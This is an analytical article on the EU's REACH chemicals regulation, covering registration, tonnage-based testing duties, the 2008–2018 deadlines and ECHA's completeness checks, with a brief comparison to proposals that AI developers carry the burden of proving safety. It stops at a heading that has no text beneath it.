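# REACH's "no data, no market" rule, its compliance record, and what it implies for AI capability evidence

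## What REACH requires and why it moved the burden of proof

REACH, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, is the main EU law on industrial chemicals. It entered into force on 1 June 2007. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it. The company, called the registrant, submits a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) describing what the substance is, how people use it and what harm it can do. Without a registration, the company may not make or sell the substance in the EU.

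The law covers solvents, metals and dyes, the ingredients of mixtures such as paint, and, to a lesser degree, the substances in finished objects such as furniture. The registration duty excludes waste, polymers (but not their building blocks), and substances to the extent that they are used in medicines or food, which have their own EU laws. A company developing a product with a few known customers can get a five-year exemption.

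### The system before REACH

Before REACH, a chemical's legal treatment depended on whether companies had declared it to be on the market in September 1981. If they had, it was an "existing" substance and they could keep selling it without new tests. Anything that came later was "new", and its maker had to test it before selling more than 10 kilograms, then run longer and more expensive studies as sales grew.

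The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that proposed REACH, reports that companies had declared 100,106 existing substances in 1981 and that some 2,700 new ones had entered the market since. Existing substances still made up more than 99% of the volume on the market, and the Commission estimated that companies were selling about 30,000 of them in quantities above a tonne. National authorities had selected some 140 as priorities for a full risk assessment, fewer than one in 200 of those 30,000, and had completed only a small number of the assessments.

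One problem was that officials had to do the assessments themselves, and each one had to cover every dangerous effect, every exposed group of people and every part of the environment. A larger problem was that the authorities could make a company run a new test only by going through a slow committee procedure and first proving that the substance might pose a serious risk. They could hardly ever prove that without test results, so a lack of data about a product benefited its seller. The European Commission said that a company that dragged out an assessment gained extra time on the market, and that companies tended to come forward with data when it helped them avoid a restriction. Firms further down the supply chain had no duty to report how they used a chemical, and officials often could not establish all its main uses.

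Lawsuits did little to fill the gap, because an injured person normally had to show that a particular substance caused the injury. That is close to impossible when the illness appears decades after exposure and nobody has tested the substance.

Companies with new products also complained, because they had to pay for tests from the tenth kilogram while competitors selling pre-1981 chemicals paid for none. The Commission accepted that this had held back innovation, including the development of safer substitutes. It also reported that about 70% of the new substances had proved dangerous when tested. That figure is only suggestive about the untested majority of older chemicals, because new substances are not a random sample of old ones and "dangerous" was a legal category that included irritants as well as carcinogens.

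### Why the burden moved to companies

The Commission proposed to put old and new substances under one system and to make companies generate the data and assess the risks. EU legislators adopted that reasoning in the regulation's preamble, which assigns responsibility for a chemical's risks to whoever makes, imports, sells or uses it. *REACH*, a 2009 article in the magazine Chemistry International, describes this reversal of the burden of proof as the law's most distinctive feature.

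Money and staff mattered as much as principle. The European Commission estimated that a basic set of tests would cost about €85,000 per substance and that the total for all 30,000 substances would be roughly €2.1 billion over eleven years, which companies would pay. It expected no net increase in public spending. Its case for the benefits was weak. The Commission conceded that they were hard to estimate reliably but argued that even a slight fall in chronic disease would repay the cost. It cited a German advisory council's figure of €29 billion a year for allergies in Europe, which covered allergies from any cause.

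The other justification is the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a harm is no reason to put off acting against it. The European Union made it a foundation of REACH in Article 1. Llored, in *Ethics and Chemical Regulation*, distinguishes policies that repair damage, policies that prevent damage science can already quantify, and policies that anticipate damage it cannot, and places REACH among the last. He gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators. No chemist, he argues, could have predicted from their composition and structure that they would deplete the ozone layer. But a standard set of toxicity tests would probably have missed the ozone effect too, and a rule that demands a fixed list of data can reveal only the kinds of harm its drafters thought to include. The Commission acknowledged in 2001 that testing until every hazard is known is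 neither possible nor desirable, because of the limits of test methods, the cost and the animals involved.

The change greatly increased scrutiny of old chemicals but in some respects reduced it for new ones. Under the old system, authorities checked every notification of a new substance above one tonne for conformity with the law. The European Commission proposed to replace these checks with spot-checks and computer screening, and to raise the threshold for mandatory testing from 10 kilograms to one tonne. It expected about 80% of substances to need only registration.

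### What registration is

Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make or sell a substance in the EU until they have registered it, wherever the regulation requires registration. The condition is registration, so nobody has to find the substance safe first.

Registration therefore differs from approval. Before a medicine goes on sale, a regulator examines the evidence and decides whether to approve it. When ECHA receives a dossier, it has three weeks to check that every required element is present. By law, this check does not cover the quality of the data. If the company hears no objection in that time, it may start production.

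ECHA's *Decision on your registration* (2023), a one-page letter to a firm in Lund, Sweden, shows what a registrant receives. Twelve days after the submission, ECHA wrote that the registration was complete and that the firm could manufacture or import the substance in a band of 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. ECHA added that it had not assessed whether the data were good or adequate, and that it might do so later.

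In a factsheet, ECHA tells the public that REACH "places the burden of proof on companies", which have to demonstrate to the agency how people can use a chemical safely. That correctly describes who does the work and pays for it. But proof usually has to convince someone, and nobody has to be convinced at the moment a company registers a chemical.

### What a dossier contains

Under Article 10 the technical dossier includes:

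- the identity of the company and of the substance;
- how the company makes the substance, and all the uses it has identified;
- the classification and labelling, which decide the warnings on the package;
- guidance on safe use;
- summaries of studies on physical properties, toxicity to people and effects on the environment;
- testing proposals, meaning plans for certain costly studies that ECHA must examine before anyone runs them;
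- exposure information, for substances between 1 and 10 tonnes;
- a note of which parts an experienced assessor has reviewed;
- any request to keep parts of the file off the internet, with reasons.

At 10 tonnes a year or more, the company must also submit a chemical safety report, and the number of required studies rises with the tonnage. ECHA generally receives a summary of each study, while the company must own the full laboratory report or have permission to refer to it. The company also chooses the assessor, if there is one.

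Most of this material concerns hazard, which differs from risk. Llored, following an EU directive on worker safety, defines hazard as an intrinsic property of a chemical with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the likelihood that the harm will occur under the actual conditions of use or exposure. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) illustrates the difference with linseed and bitter apricot kernels, which release hydrogen cyanide when chewed. The cyanide is highly toxic wherever it occurs, but people who keep to the recommended amounts should come to no harm.

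ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) sets out how a company gets from toxicity data to a conclusion about risk in its chemical safety report. From the toxicity studies, the company derives a level of exposure below which it expects no ill effect in people, called the derived no-effect level, and a matching concentration for water, soil and other parts of the environment. It then describes each use of the substance and estimates how much workers, consumers and the environment would be exposed to. If the estimates are below the no-effect levels, the risk counts as under control. If they are above, the company gathers better data or prescribes stronger protection and calculates again. The exposure steps are required only if the company has concluded that the substance meets the criteria for certain hazard classes or persists and accumulates in nature, so a company that fails to find a hazard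 may not have to assess exposure either.

A hypothetical firm in Ghent wants to make 40 tonnes a year of a new solvent, K. It first asks ECHA whether anyone has already registered K, so that it can share existing studies instead of repeating animal tests. Nobody has, so the firm collects what is already known about K, compares that with the data REACH requires at 40 tonnes, and pays a laboratory for the missing tests. A 28-day rat study shows liver damage at high doses, and from it the firm's toxicologist derives a no-effect level for workers of 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Workers filling drums would be exposed to an estimated 5 milligrams per cubic metre, or 0.8 with an extraction hood, so the safety report requires the hood. The firm prepares the dossier in ECHA's software, submits it and pays the fee. ECHA finds nothing missing and sends a registration number less than two weeks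 later, and the plant starts production. If the toxicologist misread the rat study and the correct level was 0.5, no step up to this point would have revealed the mistake.

### After the number

Later stages are meant to catch such mistakes. The registrant must update the dossier on its own initiative when it learns of new risks or uses, or when its volume moves into another band. ECHA examines testing proposals and selects some dossiers for a compliance check, in which it does check whether the data meet the requirements and can order the company to supply what is missing. Member States evaluate individual substances that give cause for concern. HSA, the Irish Health and Safety Authority, notes that requests for information at this stage can go beyond the standard list. Member States also handle enforcement. When ECHA orders a company to supply data, it warns that it will notify the enforcement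 authorities of the company's Member State if the company misses the deadline.

Authorisation is the part of REACH that resembles approval. It applies to substances of very high concern, such as certain carcinogens, once the EU has put them on a special list. After a set date, a company may use a listed substance only if the European Commission permits that particular use. According to the regulation's preamble, the applicant must show either that the risk is adequately controlled, or that the social and economic benefits justify the use and no suitable alternative exists. In 2001 the Commission expected about 1,400 substances to need authorisation, some 5% of those registered.

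Under restriction, by contrast, a substance stays on the market until the EU limits or bans it, which Article 68 allows when there is an "unacceptable risk" to health or the environment. Public authorities must show this risk, as they did before 2007, although they can now use what registrants have filed. The burden of proof has therefore moved fully to companies for authorisation and hardly at all for restriction. For registration, which covers by far the most substances, companies must produce the evidence, but its quality depends on checks made after the product is on sale.

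People who want AI developers to prove safety before release look to this rule because their problem resembles the chemicals problem of 2001, in that the public has to prove danger while sellers hold the knowledge. A 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, applied "no data, no market" to AI as a thought experiment. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both argue that developers should carry the burden of proof, the latter on the ground that developers are best placed to understand the threat. The demonstration of safety both papers call for is closer to a REACH authorisation than to a registration.

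## How data requirements rise with tonnage

The data a company must provide on a substance depends mainly on how many tonnes it makes or imports each year. Article 12 of the EU's REACH regulation sets thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes and ties each to an annex of standard information requirements, the studies and data items required by default. The annexes are cumulative, so a company above 1,000 tonnes must meet all the requirements in Annexes VII to X unless it can justify replacing or omitting a study.

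| Tonnes a year, per registrant | Annex added | Main studies added | What the dossier must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Physical properties such as vapour pressure; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; gene mutation in bacteria; acute toxicity by mouth; short-term effects on water fleas and algae; biodegradability | Results |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | Mutation tests in mammalian cells; acute toxicity by a second route; 28-day repeated-dose study; screening for harm to reproduction; short-term toxicity to fish | Results, plus a chemical safety report |
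| 100 to 1,000 | IX | 90-day repeated-dose study; prenatal developmental toxicity; long-term toxicity to fish and water fleas; breakdown in water, soil and sediment; build-up in living things; effects on soil organisms | Results or testing proposals, plus the safety report |
| 1,000 or more | X | Prenatal toxicity in a second species; extended study of reproduction; long-term effects on soil and sediment organisms; in some cases, carcinogenicity | Results or testing proposals, plus the safety report |

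These lists are minimums. A registrant must also submit any other relevant information it has, so a small importer that owns a long-term cancer study cannot leave it out.

Most of the health tests in Annex VII detect harm that appears soon after exposure. The first repeated-exposure study is required at 10 tonnes and lasts four weeks. Damage that builds up slowly may appear only in the 90-day study, which Annex IX requires in male and female rodents, according to reachonline.eu's *Toxicological Information*.

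According to *Evaluation under REACH* (2018), ECHA's review of its first ten years of checking dossiers, the agency has concentrated its compliance checks since 2015 on eight requirements from Annexes IX and X: mutagenicity, repeated-dose toxicity, prenatal toxicity, reproductive toxicity, carcinogenicity, long-term toxicity to aquatic life, biodegradation and bioaccumulation. ECHA chose them because the results let it judge whether a substance is likely to be of very high concern. A company making 60 tonnes a year has to provide simpler versions of some of these studies, and it doesn't have to provide a bioaccumulation study.

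Even the top tonnage band does not guarantee a carcinogenicity study, because Annex X makes the requirement depend on signs of danger and on how people use the substance. In 2017 ECHA wrote 151 draft decisions demanding missing data after compliance checks, and it did not request a carcinogenicity study in any of them.

### Lighter duties below 10 tonnes

A company that registers a new substance at 1 to 10 tonnes owes the whole of Annex VII. For a "phase-in" substance, roughly one that was already in commerce before REACH, it owes the full set only if the substance meets one of two criteria in Annex III:

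- There is reason to predict, for instance from a computer model, that the substance causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or that it persists and accumulates in nature.
- The substance has dispersive uses, particularly in consumer products, and there is reason to predict that it would fall into any of the health or environmental hazard classes.

If neither applies, the company must submit only the physical and chemical data from Annex VII, plus any other information it already has. It does not have to test for toxicity.

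Using predictions to decide which substances need testing saves money and spares animals when a substance is probably harmless. But a computer model trained on well-studied chemicals may predict poorly for an unusual one, so substances that nobody has studied are among the most likely to escape testing. REACH was supposed to prevent that, but this part of the law still partly allows it.

From 10 tonnes, a company must submit more studies and a chemical safety report, which under Article 14 covers physical hazards such as explosiveness as well as toxicity. The company must apply the protective measures identified in its assessment and, where suitable, recommend them to customers in its safety data sheets. The report can leave out health risks from use in cosmetics and food packaging because other EU laws cover those risks.

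Below 10 tonnes, the company supplies only brief information on exposure. It does not have to calculate a no-effect level or compare one with what workers breathe in. An inspector checking whether 9 tonnes of a solvent were safe to handle in a particular workshop might find toxicity data in the dossier but no conclusion about whether workers there could handle the solvent safely.

### Testing proposals

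For the studies in Annexes VII and VIII, the dossier must contain results or a justification for their absence. For those in Annexes IX and X, a company without results must file a testing proposal and a time schedule. *Annex X* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2007) sets out this duty for the top band. The proposal is enough to pass the completeness check, so the company gets its registration number and can sell thousands of tonnes of the substance while the 90-day study, the prenatal study and the long-term environmental studies are still only planned.

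REACH's "no data, no market" rule holds for the basic tests. For the most informative tests, a company can enter the market with only a plan to carry them out, unless the studies already exist, as they did for some long-established chemicals.

The delay is reasonable because many of these tests use large numbers of vertebrate animals, and ECHA examines each proposal first so that companies do not repeat an existing study or run a badly designed one. But according to an ECHA factsheet, a dossier above 100 tonnes can count as complete without the reproductive screening study if it contains a proposal for a prenatal study. A company that first registers at 120 tonnes can therefore start selling with less evidence on reproduction than a competitor at 12 tonnes. Annex I provides some protection by requiring the company to record and recommend interim safety measures while it waits for results,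 but the company has to choose those measures without knowing what the tests will show.

ECHA's *Dossier Evaluation* (2023), the agency's internal procedure, sets out what happens to a proposal:

1. If the test involves vertebrates, ECHA publishes the proposal and gives anyone 45 days to send in existing studies.
2. ECHA's experts consider whether the test is necessary and suitable, and write a draft decision.
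3. The registrants have 30 days to comment, and then the Member States have 30 days to propose amendments.
4. If no Member State proposes one, ECHA adopts the decision. Otherwise the registrants can comment again, and a committee of Member States has 60 days to agree unanimously. If it fails, the European Commission decides.
5. The decision sets a date for the results. The registrants have 90 days to tell ECHA which of them will run the test, and three months in which to appeal.

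ECHA can accept the proposal, reject it, change the test or add others. These decisions take judgement, and two regulators can decide differently on the same proposal. Britain kept its own version of REACH after leaving the EU, with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) as regulator. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* describes a company that sent the same proposal for a tin compound to both regulators. HSE called for a mutation test in cultured mammalian cells, while ECHA called for a test of DNA damage in living animals. The company ran the animal test, and HSE accepted it for the British dossier too.

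By the end of 2017, ECHA had examined 1,348 testing proposals and issued 806 decisions, which called for 1,588 tests. About 61% of the tests concerned toxicity to people, most often the prenatal and 90-day studies, and 31% concerned toxicity to wildlife or what happens to the substance in the environment. ECHA held 1,087 public consultations and received 826 pieces of information in response.

More recent counts cover different stages of the process, so they are not directly comparable from year to year. ECHA examined 161 proposals and issued 92 decisions in 2024, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. For 2025, ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 70 draft decisions, against a forecast of 50.

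ECHA must prepare a draft decision on a testing proposal for a new substance within 180 days. It had longer for existing substances: until 2012 for proposals from companies that registered by the 2010 deadline, and until 2016 for those that registered by the 2013 deadline. Registrants eventually submitted most of the studies. Between 2012 and 2017, ECHA recorded 543 follow-ups to testing-proposal decisions in which the registrant had met the requirement, and 93 in which it notified national authorities that the registrant had not.

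### One firm that grows and ten that stay small

Suppose a firm in Turin has registered a new dye at 8 tonnes a year. It has supplied the Annex VII results and a little information on exposure.

When orders rise and the firm makes 12 tonnes, Article 12(2) requires it to tell ECHA immediately what additional information it needs. ECHA then tells the firm about any existing studies it could share. The firm obtains the Annex VIII results, including the 28-day study, writes its first chemical safety report and updates its dossier. The duty arises when the quantity reaches 10 tonnes, so the firm did not have to order the 28-day study while it was making 9 tonnes. Article 12(2) also does not require the firm to stop at 10 tonnes until the results are in.

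At 120 tonnes a year, the firm notifies ECHA again and files testing proposals for the missing Annex IX studies. If ECHA uses its full 180 days and the registrant and the Member States each take their full 30 days, the decision comes after about eight months. ECHA found in 2018 that registrants needed two or three years on average to deliver the studies it demanded after compliance checks, and those were often the same kinds of studies. At that pace, the firm will have sold between 320 and 440 tonnes of the dye before ECHA gets the results.

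At 1,200 tonnes, the company notifies ECHA a third time and proposes the Annex X studies. If sales have grown quickly, the laboratory may not have finished the 90-day study from the previous step.

If ten unrelated firms each make 9 tonnes of the dye, they put 90 tonnes on the market. A single producer of 90 tonnes would have to submit the Annex VIII studies and a chemical safety report, but none of the ten firms has to, because Article 12 counts quantity "per manufacturer or importer". The gap widens at higher volumes. Eleven firms making 95 tonnes each could sell 1,045 tonnes without having to propose any study from Annexes IX or X.

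Companies that register the same substance must submit most of their hazard data jointly, but Article 11 makes each company responsible only for the data required in its own tonnage band. If one of the ten firms increased its volume to 12 tonnes a year, it alone would have to provide the Annex VIII studies.

One practical advantage of counting by company is that a firm knows its own output. It usually does not know its competitors', so under a market-wide total its legal duties could change without its knowledge. But the number of companies making the dye makes no difference to the people and rivers exposed to it.

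### Tonnage as a stand-in for exposure

Officials have to decide which tests to require before they can see any results. Exposure would be a better guide than quantity, but it depends on what customers do with the substance, and before REACH the authorities often could not find that out. Quantity is easy to measure because it appears in production records, invoices and customs papers, and an inspector can check it without any toxicology. Some AI laws use training compute for similar reasons. Larger quantities also tend to mean that more workers handle the substance and more of it escapes, and a company with larger sales can more easily pay for tests.

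As a guide to risk, however, quantity is only one of three factors. A crude measure of the danger from a substance is

*Q × f ÷ N*

where *Q* is the yearly quantity, *f* is the share that reaches people or the environment, and *N* is the dose below which no harm occurs. The tonnage bands track *Q* alone.

The fraction released and the toxicity can easily outweigh tonnage. Suppose 5,000 tonnes of one chemical stays inside sealed equipment and one part in a million leaks out each year, which is 5 kilograms. If a cleaning product contains 5 tonnes of another chemical and 80% of it evaporates during use, 4,000 kilograms escape. The second chemical is in the lowest tonnage band and the first is in the highest, yet 800 times as much of the second is released. If the second is also a thousand times more toxic, multiplying tonnage, fraction released and toxicity gives a figure 800,000 times higher.

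The law corrects for this fairly well in one direction, by reducing requirements where exposure is limited. Companies must submit much less data on intermediates, which are substances made only to be turned into something else, if they keep them under strictly controlled conditions. If such an intermediate stays on the site where it was made, the company need not run any new tests, whatever the quantity. Article 13 also allows companies to omit some of the longer toxicity studies where exposure and safety measures justify it.

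The corrections for potent substances made in small amounts are weaker. Annex III can at most require the full Annex VII data set, which does not include a 28-day study of repeated exposure. A Member State can demand more through a substance evaluation, and in 2018 ECHA expected this to happen more often once low-volume chemicals had entered the system. But ECHA issued only 12 final decisions under this process in 2025, when companies registered 362 substances for the first time. At least 322 of those substances were registered below 100 tonnes, so the companies did not have to propose any Annex IX studies for them.

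ECHA's screening suggests that high tonnage is a poor predictor of concern. In 2025 the agency screened 119 substances that companies had registered above 100 tonnes the year before, and judged that 18 might need restriction or an official EU hazard classification. Some of the other 101 may look harmless only because data are missing. More importantly, the screening left out the lower tonnage bands, so it doesn't show how many dangerous substances they contain. In 2018 ECHA asked how it would find candidates for risk reduction among low-volume substances it had little data on.

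Polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, are exempt from registration, so a company can make a million tonnes of one without entering any tonnage band. According to the regulation's preamble on reachonline.eu, the exemption was to last until the EU could select the polymers that need registration. It is still in force. A Dutch government paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen lists polymer registration and wider duties at low tonnages among the ideas for revising REACH. According to Lorusso's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026), the European Parliament's environment committee announced in April 2026 that the European Commission would not proceed.

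Sharp thresholds also give companies a reason to stay below them. Suppose a firm earns €5 a kilogram on a substance and could raise sales from 9 tonnes to 12, for an extra profit of €15,000 a year. If the Annex VIII studies and the safety report cost €200,000, the firm would need more than 13 years to recover the money, and it might well turn down the extra sales. It might also leave the 3 tonnes to another company that is still below the threshold. The public would then be exposed to the same quantity, but nobody would run the tests. The incentive is probably weaker at 100 tonnes, where the immediate duty is to file proposals and the company pays for the laboratory work later.

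Totals for each band cannot show how often firms limit their tonnage to stay below a threshold. In Britain, 83 of the 116 registrations of new substances that HSE received between 2021 and 2025 were for 1 to 10 tonnes. Companies could be holding back at 9 tonnes, but the figures fit equally well if new chemicals simply start at low volumes. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need the exact tonnages, and would look for a cluster of registrants just under 10 tonnes and a shortage just above.

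## Registering existing chemicals, 2008 to 2018, and the check on entry

When REACH entered into force in June 2007, companies were already selling tens of thousands of chemicals without the data that the law demanded. If "no data, no market" had applied to these chemicals at once, most would have become illegal to sell. The regulation therefore let companies keep selling them while they prepared their dossiers. It set three deadlines, the last eleven years after the law took effect.

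### Pre-registration and the three deadlines

The transition covered these existing, or "phase-in", substances. To benefit from it, a company had to pre-register each substance with ECHA between 1 June and 1 December 2008. The company gave the substance's name, its own contact details, and the expected tonnage band and registration deadline. It paid no fee and supplied no hazard data. Companies that had pre-registered the same substance then joined a forum to share studies. A company with a new substance had to register it before selling it.

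| Deadline | Existing substances due | Dossiers | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes a year or more; from 100 tonnes if classified as very toxic to aquatic life; from 1 tonne if classified as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm | 20,723 | 3,483 |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 9,084 | 2,998 |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes | 33,363 | 11,114 |

The figures for the first deadline come from ECHA (2011), for the second from ECHA's *REACH 2013* (2013), and for the third from *Registration post 2018*, a presentation by an ECHA scientist (Braunschweiler, 2018). The 2018 figure for substances includes some that other companies had already registered at higher tonnages. The Food Packaging Forum reported that by September 2018 ECHA had issued registration numbers for 10,708 of the 11,114 substances, and 7,462 of those were new to the register.

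ECHA's running totals are higher because they also include new substances and chemicals that companies had notified under the old law. At the end of 2017, ECHA counted 67,005 registrations of 17,143 substances, from 12,242 companies. By the final deadline, companies had submitted 88,319 registrations of 21,551 substances, including some that ECHA had not finished checking.

The schedule put the largest volumes and the worst known hazards first. But the early deadline for hazardous substances applied only to those that companies or authorities had already classified. A firm making 5 tonnes a year of a known carcinogen had to register it by 2010, while a firm making the same amount of a carcinogen that nobody had tested had until 2018. Sellers therefore still benefited from a lack of data during the transition, as they had before REACH.

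### Fewer substances than forecast

ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as REACH passes final milestone* (2018) compares the results with forecasts of 30,000 substances and 90,000 dossiers. Companies submitted only 2% fewer dossiers than forecast, but registered 28% fewer substances. On average, about four companies registered each substance, compared with the three implied by the forecasts.

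The shortfall in existing chemicals was probably larger than that, because the 21,551 includes new substances, while the 30,000 comes from the European Commission's 2001 estimate of existing substances sold above a tonne. The substances that entered the register at the three deadlines add up to about 14,000, less than half the estimate.

One explanation is that companies dropped products that did not earn enough to justify the cost of registration. CIRS's *Data analysis of REACH registration from 2010-2018*, a consultancy's summary, reports that many had cut products from their ranges since pre-registering. Another is that some companies kept selling without registering, a concern that a European association of small businesses raised repeatedly, according to the Food Packaging Forum. The estimate may also have been too high. The register cannot show which explanation is right, because it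 lists only the substances that companies registered. To find out, inspectors would have to look for unregistered chemicals in factories and at ports.

ECHA had trouble predicting which substances companies would register, even shortly before a deadline. In November 2011 it began asking companies what they planned to register by May 2013. After removing duplicates and cancelled plans, it expected 3,103 substances, which was within 4% of the number registered. But companies did not register 933 of those substances by the deadline, and they registered 828 that nobody had announced. ECHA could use the survey to plan its workload, but customers could not rely on it to learn whether a particular chemical would remain available.

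### The completeness check, step by step

Article 20 of the European Union's regulation governs what happens when a dossier arrives.

1. ECHA gives the submission a number and a date.
2. It checks that the dossier contains every element required for the tonnage band and that the company has paid the fee.
3. It has three weeks to do this. For existing substances submitted in the last two months before a deadline, it has three months from the deadline.
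4. If something is missing, ECHA must tell the company what it is and set a reasonable date for supplying it. ECHA then checks the dossier a second time.
5. If the dossier is now complete, ECHA issues a registration number, dated back to the day of submission. If the company has failed to complete it in time, ECHA rejects the registration and keeps the fee. The company can appeal.

ECHA must also tell the company's Member State within 30 days of submission that the dossier is in the database. Under Article 20(2), the check does not include any assessment of "the quality or the adequacy of any data or justifications submitted".

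Very few dossiers failed at the first two deadlines. By March 2011, ECHA had approved 20,175 of the 20,723 dossiers for the 2010 deadline and rejected 26. It was waiting for payment or further information on the rest. In 2013 it issued registration numbers for 9,030 of 9,084 dossiers and was waiting for 17 companies to resubmit. The other 37 dossiers failed because the companies had not paid.

The low failure rate is weak evidence of the dossiers' quality because the check was fully automated for the first eight years. Führ, Schenten and colleagues (2020) explain in *Advancing REACH*, a study for the German Environment Agency, that a dossier passed if each required field contained at least some letters or digits. ECHA also gave companies a tool to run the same check before submitting. ClientEarth, an environmental law group quoted in the study, objected that a company could type random characters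 until the tool showed a green light.

Suppose a firm wants to register 40 tonnes a year of a dye but has not done the 28-day rat study. It may omit the study if it can show that people will not be exposed to the dye, and the software has a field for this justification. The dossier fails if this field is blank. Before June 2016, it would have passed if the firm had typed "n/a" or "The study is too expensive", although the law doesn't accept cost as a reason.

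ECHA staff now read some of these entries and would probably stop both. But suppose the firm writes, "Workers are not exposed, because they handle the dye only in closed equipment." The law accepts that reason, so the dossier can pass even if workers tip the dye out of open sacks. At this stage, staff check that the firm has given a relevant reason. Whether the reason is true is a question of adequacy, which ECHA assesses only in a compliance check, if there is one.

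### The manual checks added in 2016

Critics attacked the automated check for years. The chair of the European Parliament's environment committee wrote to ECHA's director about it in 2012. Some in industry also objected, because companies received a registration number whether they had paid for real studies or filled the fields with nonsense.

ECHA considered the problem small. Sanchez Saez, an ECHA official, referred in a 2015 presentation, *Updated completeness check*, to a "very limited number of dossiers bypassing the system", but acknowledged that ECHA had not changed the process since setting it up in 2008. In March 2016 ECHA's Board of Appeal ruled in a dispute over a charcoal registration that the software's limits did not excuse the agency from its duty to check completeness. ECHA conceded that the dossier contained text that clearly did not meet the requirements. Führ and colleagues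 treat the ruling as the turning point, but Sanchez Saez had presented the plan for manual checks four months earlier, so the ruling probably reinforced a decision ECHA had already made.

Since 21 June 2016 the software has flagged certain dossiers for ECHA staff to read. The staff look at where a company departs from the standard requirements, for instance by omitting a study, leaving out the chemical safety report or describing the substance incompletely. They also check that a company proposing an animal test has explained why no alternative would work. According to Sanchez Saez, the aim was to stop dossiers with "manifestly irrelevant data" while staying within the scope of a completeness check.

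Teknoscienze's *REACH NEWS* reports that in the first eight months, ECHA staff asked companies to improve 329 dossiers, 20% of those they had read. The most common problems were the identity of the substance, in 180 dossiers, and the justification for omitting data, in 136.

Over the whole of 2017, companies submitted 15,558 dossiers, including updates, and ECHA staff read 4,752 of them. They sent back 1,211, about a quarter of those they read, even though ECHA had announced the checks long in advance. Companies fixed about 95% of these at the second attempt. ECHA rejected 74 dossiers, or 0.5% of all submissions, and only 22 of these were first registrations. The rest were updates, and the companies that sent them generally kept their existing registrations.

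The failure rate of one in four does not apply to all dossiers, because the software selected the ones most likely to have problems. ECHA examined a sample of dossiers from the first year and found significant improvements in most cases. A brief reading by a person, with no judgement of scientific quality, was enough to get some companies to replace an invalid excuse for a missing study with experimental results or a computer prediction.

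REACH put the most dangerous chemicals first, so their dossiers went through the weakest check. Companies registered the high-volume substances and the known carcinogens in 2010 and 2013, when the check accepted any characters in a required field. The manual check came later and applies only when a company submits a new dossier or an update. By the end of 2017, companies had never updated about two-thirds of the registrations in the database.

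ECHA rechecked some old dossiers. EcoMundo's *4 registration dossiers revoked by ECHA* (2017), a consultancy's blog post, describes a campaign targeting companies that had passed the check by stating that a study was not ready. In 2016 ECHA asked for the missing information on more than 140 endpoints in 39 registrations. By the final deadline, companies had adequately updated 35 of them, and two registrations, both from one company, lost their validity. It is unclear how many such checks ECHA has made in total.

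Manual checks also have drawbacks. Companies can still test a dossier against the automated rules before filing it, but CIRS's *ECHA Delivers the First Results of Enhanced Completeness Check* points out that they cannot do this for the part that staff check. In a survey for ECHA, one company reported that it had filed two similar dossiers within a few weeks, giving the same reason for omitting data, and that one passed and the other failed. The consultants who ran the survey concluded that the checks were inconsistent. Führ and colleagues reasonably object that a single case cannot support that conclusion.

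The check excluded the contents of the chemical safety report for even longer. ECHA planned to include them from April 2020 but postponed this to October because of the pandemic.

### Why the check on entry was only formal

Legislators had practical reasons for keeping scientific judgement out of the check. Companies submitted 15,366 of the 20,723 dossiers for the 2010 deadline in the last two months before it, and ECHA had three months to deal with them. Führ and colleagues cite an estimate that one full-time employee can complete five compliance checks a year. At that rate, checking each of the 3,483 substances due in 2010 once would have taken about 700 person-years, and ECHA would have needed about 2,800 people to finish in three months.

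The other reason was that these chemicals were already in use. If ECHA had refused to register a common solvent until it was satisfied with the data, the paint makers that depended on it would have had to stop production or find a substitute, even though the gap in the dossier was not their fault. A regulator that can only approve or halt an existing product will be under great pressure to approve it. Delaying a new product costs the company future sales, which is easier for everyone else to bear.

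A mechanical test also applies to every company in the same way and is easy to defend on appeal. When ECHA revised its automated rules in 2015, it said each rule must be based on a specific legal requirement and be clear enough for non-experts. Companies can predict the result of a mechanical test, which matters if failing it means losing access to the market.

These arguments justify the absence of a scientific review in 2010, but not the acceptance of meaningless characters. For the 2018 deadline, ECHA had to process more dossiers than in 2010, with the manual checks in operation, and by early September it had issued registration numbers for 97% of them. It rejected about 1%. Those dossiers had arrived over a longer period, but the total number of registrations still grew by roughly 20,000 in the last five months. ECHA could probably have had staff read doubtful entries from the start,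 as long as they did not have to judge the science.

### What staging cost

Staggered deadlines let companies spread the cost, kept laboratories from receiving every order at once, and put the chemicals with the largest volumes first. They also gave ECHA time to learn from the first two deadlines and improve its check before the third, when many small firms registered for the first time.

The drawback was that companies went on selling chemicals without the required data. A firm that made 90 tonnes a year of an ordinary existing substance could sell about 900 tonnes between the start of pre-registration in June 2008 and the deadline in May 2018 without submitting any test results. Unless the firm registered early, REACH gave people who worked with the substance over that decade no more information than the old law had.

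Even after a substance was registered, the results of longer studies could be years away. With the 2013 dossiers, companies submitted 770 testing proposals, 563 of them for tests on animals. If ECHA took until its 2016 limit to draft a decision and the laboratory then needed two or three years, the results came in 2018 or 2019, when the substance had been on sale under REACH for more than a decade. ECHA had until June 2022 to draft decisions on proposals that arrived by June 2018.

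Still, REACH was far faster than the old system, which had only about 140 priority substances by 2001. Companies filed dossiers on about 14,000 existing substances in eleven years. Many dossiers had gaps, but officials at least had a list of what was on the market, who made it and what it was used for. The EU also kept to its deadlines, including the 2018 one that companies had known about since 2007.

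### Britain's postponed deadlines

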